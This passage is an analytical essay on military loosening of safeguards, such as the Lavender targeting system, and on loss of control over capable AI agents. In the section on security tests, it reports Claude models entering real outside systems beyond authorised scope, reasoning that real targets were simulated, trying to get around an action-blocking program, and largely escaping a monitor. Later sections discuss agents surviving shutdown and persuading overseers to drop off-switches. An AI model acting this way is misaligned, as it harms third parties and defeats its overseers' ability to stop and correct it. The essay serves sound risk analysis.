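The best-known case of loosened checks on targeting software is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. In an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, six Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake.

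Officers still had to approve each target, but one said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly confirming that the person was a man. At that speed, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant. Keating repeats the magazine's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp".

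Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. In the override calculation, such a limit sets how many bystanders' deaths a commander may accept to kill one militant. If the limit was 20 and one identification in ten was wrong, ten strikes on junior militants could kill nine militants and 201 civilians, including the person misidentified. The reported rules would have allowed this, but the figure does not estimate what happened in a typical strike.

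The Israeli military disputed much of this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The accounts may conflict partly because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their practice. An army can require an independent examination while officers working through thousands of names spend 20 seconds on each. But the officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army has been able to check the approval records.

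The evidence that Israel loosened its rules is firmer. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October, an order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier fighting, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, or at most a few. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack, but said its forces had followed the law.

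If the officers' account is right, Lavender was not a control failure, because the army knew the error rate and accepted it. The software made it possible to strike far more people, and looser rules allowed the army to kill more bystanders in each strike. A more accurate program would have marked fewer people by mistake, but it would not have changed how many bystanders the army was willing to kill.

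### American changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States loosened several safeguards before its war with Iran. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones without asking the White House. That September he told a meeting of generals that the United States would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much they changed.

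Hegseth argues that restrictive rules get Americans killed because soldiers hesitate, and that can be true in a firefight. But looser rules can also increase the threat. A 2010 study by Luke Condra and colleagues found that attacks in Afghan districts rose for weeks after international forces killed civilians there. A commander who leaves this out when deciding whether to override a limit will underestimate the danger of loosening the rules.

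The Pentagon also cut the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. A 2022 plan had created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the commands that run operations, and Congress wrote the centre into law. In March 2025, news reports revealed that the Pentagon planned to close it. By the time of the Minab strike, the cuts had left Central Command with a single specialist. These cuts are harder to defend than an automatic firing mode, because specialists who check a target list weeks before a war don't slow down anyone under fire. Removing them raises the chance of failure without doing much to reduce the threat.

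Policy on AI has moved in the same direction. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to treat obstacles to AI, including slow testing and certification, as if the country were at war. He also wrote that it must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy applies the override calculation to the whole department, without any numbers. In June, President Trump ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

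A Pentagon official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official did not say what the model was for. Four days may be enough for a model that drafts emails, but it leaves little time to find out how a model behaves when it helps to choose targets.

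The same article reports that Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon refused and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hegseth argued that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. His argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The refusal doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to build such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply if it did. But the directive allows waivers, and Anthropic wanted a limit that officials could not waive by themselves.

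Other changes have more to do with buying weapons than with using them. The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth has also issued orders to speed up defences against drones. One of them aims to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot drones down (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The case for that is strong, since a base without such weapons is exposed while it waits for approval. The reform's safety depends on which steps officials remove, because some may test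 whether the weapons would hit friendly aircraft.

Premise 5 is too narrow, since many of these changes came before the war with Iran. Safeguards also loosen when officials fear falling behind a rival or missing a deadline. Scharre gives a peacetime example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The developers of the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because they were behind schedule. The problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The program's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

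In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make what they call a speculative argument that even smaller wars may leave governments short of time and resources, and so push them to deploy AI before it is safe. The argument depends on how much the safety measures reduce speed or capability. Armed forces also want weapons that work reliably in battle, even when they are in a hurry to deploy them.

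### Civilian operators who bypass safeguards

Civilians also switch off safety systems. Before the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the operators disconnected the emergency cooling and blocked some of the signals that would have shut the reactor down, so that they could finish a delayed test. The first international report mostly blamed them. A revised report in 1992 put more of the blame on the reactor's design and concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling probably made no difference. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. Uber disabled it whenever the company's own software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour.

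Civilian engineers sometimes override safety limits as deliberately as navies do. Pumps for fire sprinklers often lack the overload protection of ordinary pumps, because it is better to lose a pump than the building. NASA used battle short settings during critical parts of the Apollo missions.

Military overrides are easier to justify than those at Chernobyl and Uber, because a warship's captain may be saving the crew, while the Chernobyl operators had little to gain beyond a finished test and Uber wanted a smoother ride. Military overrides are also harder to prevent. A regulator could reasonably have forbidden the Chernobyl test, but nobody could sensibly forbid a captain under attack to keep the ship's engines running. A single order can also loosen a safeguard for a whole army, as Israel's did in October 2023, whereas the Chernobyl operators' override affected one reactor.

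### Whether military overrides are at least authorised and recorded

Battle short is in some ways a model of how to bypass a safeguard. Unlike the Chernobyl operators, who were improvising, its designers decide in advance which limits to keep. The captain decides when to use it, and a light or horn reminds the crew that it is on. Some American fighters in the Second World War had a wire across the throttle that a pilot could break to get extra power for about five minutes. Mechanics who saw the broken wire knew to inspect the engine.

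But military crews also improvise. The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* describes a US Navy program whose designers left a file editor in the operating system so maintenance staff could update the software. Sailors found it and used it to fix problems themselves. One of their fixes also bypassed a safety interlock. No weapon was launched by accident, but the handbook rates the potential for it as very high. The sailors hadn't meant to override a safeguard, so nobody authorised the override or recorded it as one.

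Loosened procedures are even harder to detect. An officer's 20-second approval of a target looks the same in the record as one that followed an hour's work. There is no automatic alert when a command loses its civilian-protection specialists, or when commanders get used to ignoring warnings about old intelligence. Investigators can find out later that somebody pressed a battle override button, but they may never learn how carefully people checked a target.

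Armed forces could make some of these changes more visible by recording how long each approval took and what the officer looked at. They could also make overrides end automatically. The Pentagon's guidelines on electronic equipment already recommend this for the switches that let technicians work on live equipment with its door open. Closing the door should cancel the bypass, so that the protection doesn't depend on a technician remembering to restore it. A looser rule of engagement could likewise expire after a week unless a commander renewed it and gave a reason.

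## When the failing system is a capable AI agent

None of the military systems described so far tried to stop people from correcting it. The Patriot batteries misread radar tracks, the Zagreb drone released a loose parachute, and Maven showed staff an old record of a school. But a capable AI agent makes its own plans, can pursue a goal for hours or days, and may work around the people who could switch it off.

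### Loss of control in the strong sense

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two official definitions of loss of control that come close to the strong sense, in which overseers cannot reliably stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". A runaway drone would not meet the second definition, because it would soon run out of fuel.

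Loss of control can be active, when the AI works to undermine its overseers, or passive, when people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. One officer said he spent 20 seconds approving each target from Israel's Lavender targeting system. Such brief review is close to passive loss of control, even though Lavender had no goals of its own.

It also matters whose control is lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control comes in levels and is relative to whoever holds it. A battalion could lose control of an agent that headquarters can still disconnect, and a hacked agent could be out of its owner's control but under an enemy's. The paper also argues that people can lose control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

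### What changes when the system makes plans

A single drone with four missiles can do only limited damage before it runs out of ammunition. But an agent that assigns missions to 200 such drones could direct 800 missiles before anyone reloaded, and crews would keep reloading the drones as long as the agent's orders looked normal.

Late discovery is also more harmful when the failing system is an agent. If a faulty weapon does the same harm every day, finding the fault after 20 days instead of 10 doubles the damage. An agent could use the extra time to gain access to more systems. If it started with one system, added one a day, and did one unit of harm a day with each, the total would be 55 units after 10 days and 210 after 20, nearly four times as much. Unlike a faulty radar, an agent pursuing a goal its overseers would reject may also have a reason to hide what it is doing.

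Human approval offers less protection if the agent supplies the facts that the human relies on. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a false report from a chatbot, even though the chatbot was not trying to start a confrontation. An agent aiming to start one could write such a report deliberately.

A capable AI agent's actions could also look more like an attack than a random fault would. Random faults often look odd, like the false warning of a five-missile attack that Stanislav Petrov doubted. An agent's actions would fit together because it had planned them, so a foreign government would have less reason to suspect a malfunction.

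### Claude's break-ins during security tests

There is no public record of an army losing control of such an agent, and the closest evidence comes from an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during tests. The company added a fourth incident in September. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected.

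| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
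| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. By September, it had decided that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5, for instance, took the 2026 date on the systems as evidence that somebody had staged them. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

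These were control failures, but not loss of control in the strong sense. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, and no one had tried and failed to stop them. The closest thing to resistance came in a few reruns with a program that blocks dangerous actions, where Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, though only in simple ways. Anthropic thinks the program would mostly have stopped it.

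The incidents also went unnoticed for months. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic found it in August. By the end of July the company had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitoring programs would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An overseer who relies on an agent's own account of its actions could make the same mistake.

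Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believes that cutting off the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but armed forces could not isolate an agent that needs a connection to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

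### Agents that train in simulations

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but one of its hypotheses also applies to armed forces. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Suppose an agent has learned that only one situation in 10,000 is real and the rest are simulated. It then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real situation as in a simulated one. Someone who started with even odds would now be 99% sure that the situation was real, but the agent would still put the chance at about 1%. Language models don't necessarily reason like this, but the example shows why evidence that seems obvious to a person may not convince an agent.

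Armed forces will probably train combat agents mostly in simulations, because real battles are rare and mistakes in them kill people. In its January strategy, the Pentagon announced a project to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). Another project, Ender's Foundry, will speed up AI simulations and link them more closely to development and operations. Its name seems to come from *Ender's Game*, a novel whose hero destroys an alien species in what he thinks is a training exercise.

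An agent could mistake a real operation for an exercise, the reverse of the 1979 NORAD error, in which screens showed a simulated attack as real. It might then accept casualties or a risk of escalation that it would otherwise avoid. Telling it that the operation is real might not help, because a realistic exercise could include the same message. An enemy could also plant false signs of an exercise. Soldiers also train in simulations and seldom confuse them with war, but they usually know how they got to the battlefield, and an agent might not.

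A better safeguard would be to train agents to behave the same way whether or not they think a situation is real. Developers would then have to penalise recklessness even in exercises where it does no harm.

### Secrecy and early deployment

Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its own review two days later and found the three incidents the next day. It then published them and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records.

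Secrecy could break this chain if the failure happened in a classified military programme, because other developers might never hear of it. The Pentagon's strategy lists further AI projects in a classified annex. Armed forces have investigators with security clearances, but after the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Civilian AI safety is not fully open either. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US government and AI companies are working on secret safety measures.

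The strategy also leaves little time to find problems. It calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Armed forces that met the 30-day target could be using a model before its developer knew how it misbehaved.

Companies face similar pressure. Anthropic left some safety training out of Mythos 5, including exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks a task, partly because employees found the version without this training much more usable. The company now considers the decision a mistake.

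### Equipment built to keep working under attack

Armed forces try to build systems that an enemy cannot switch off. They keep spare command posts, several communication links and backup power, and they want drones that keep operating when jamming cuts the signal. If an AI agent ran on such equipment, the same features could make the agent harder for its owners to stop.

Suppose an agent runs at several sites and can keep running from any one of them. An enemy attack has an 80% chance of destroying each site, and a shutdown order from the agent's owners has a 95% chance of working at each one.

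| Number of sites | Chance that the enemy destroys them all | Chance that the owners shut them all down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

With ten sites, the agent would probably survive an attack, but the owners would have a 40% chance of failing to shut down at least one site. This assumes that the sites fail independently and that the agent does not interfere.

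A stop command is also a weakness, because an enemy who learned it could disarm the whole force. Like a nuclear weapon, it must always work for its owner and never for anyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that agents will persuade their overseers that easily accessible off-switches are a needless liability. Officers might be easier to persuade than most people, because the argument is partly true in their case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that a sufficiently advanced AI might get around any control mechanism that stood between it and its goals.

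But an owner may still be able to stop a system that resists an enemy. The owner knows where the sites are, can send someone to cut the power, and can protect a stop command with a secret code. Dubber and Lazar, who worry about military cyber agents that spread across many networks, accept that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm from weapons platforms. The owner could lose these advantages if the agent managed the codes or gave orders to the people guarding the sites.

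Civilian cloud services also keep copies in several places, so a fire or power cut does not stop them. Armed forces go further because they expect someone to try to shut their systems down. That makes this argument stronger than the ones about secrecy and haste.

### Whether smaller wars make loss of control more likely

Kempkey and colleagues examine whether wars other than those between great powers increase the danger. These include civil wars, proxy wars, and wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as the US war with Iran. They suggest two ways, besides hasty deployment, that such wars could add to the danger.

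A state worn down by a long war may use AI to replace officials and officers it no longer has. A misaligned system would then have more information and authority to misuse. But AI could also help the remaining staff keep better records and supervise more closely.

Failures may also be harder to find and stop in a war zone. Outsiders may not see what happened or may be unable to trace it to a rogue AI. Even if they could, there may be nobody with both the authority and the access to shut the system down. Satellite images could help outsiders see what happened, but wouldn't give them access to servers held by a militia.

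Nearly all of this is conjecture. Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative of their three hypotheses and do not estimate the risk. They assume that smaller states or armed groups will get AI capable enough to escape control, and they are unsure whether smaller wars add pressure beyond ordinary competition in AI. The best-supported step is that war can speed up adoption, as Maven's growth during the war with Iran suggests. But Maven does not resist correction, so its growth doesn't support the later steps.

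### Whether it matters who deployed the agent

Some researchers think the danger would be much the same if no army were involved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) focuses on the companies' own use of AI agents for research. Misaligned agents could pass on their misalignment by influencing how a company trains its next, more capable models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a scenario in which a superintelligence recruits foreign governments by promising to help them dominate the world. People would have about as much control over such a system as small children have over an adult.

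On this view, a highly capable agent could do harm through ordinary computers and the people it persuades. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists deception, programming and long-term planning among the abilities that worry researchers most, and none of these requires a weapon. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI also happened in tests of company models, without military involvement. But armed forces would be less likely to disclose such incidents, so this is weak evidence that they have had fewer.

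The more capable an agent is, the less its starting point matters. If an agent outside the armed forces had a 1% chance of gaining control of weapons, an agent already in charge of them would have a 100-fold advantage. If the outside agent's chance were 90%, the starting point would hardly matter. The Claude models in the July report got into poorly protected systems, which is much easier than taking over a missile battery. Starting with access to weapons could make a large difference for agents like these, but might make almost none for a superintelligence.

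The company that trained the agent matters in either case. Armed forces can decide which weapons an agent may use, but when they buy a commercial model, they also get any flaws from its training. If agents at an AI company had passed their misalignment on to a new model, the Pentagon's target could put that model into military use within 30 days of its release.
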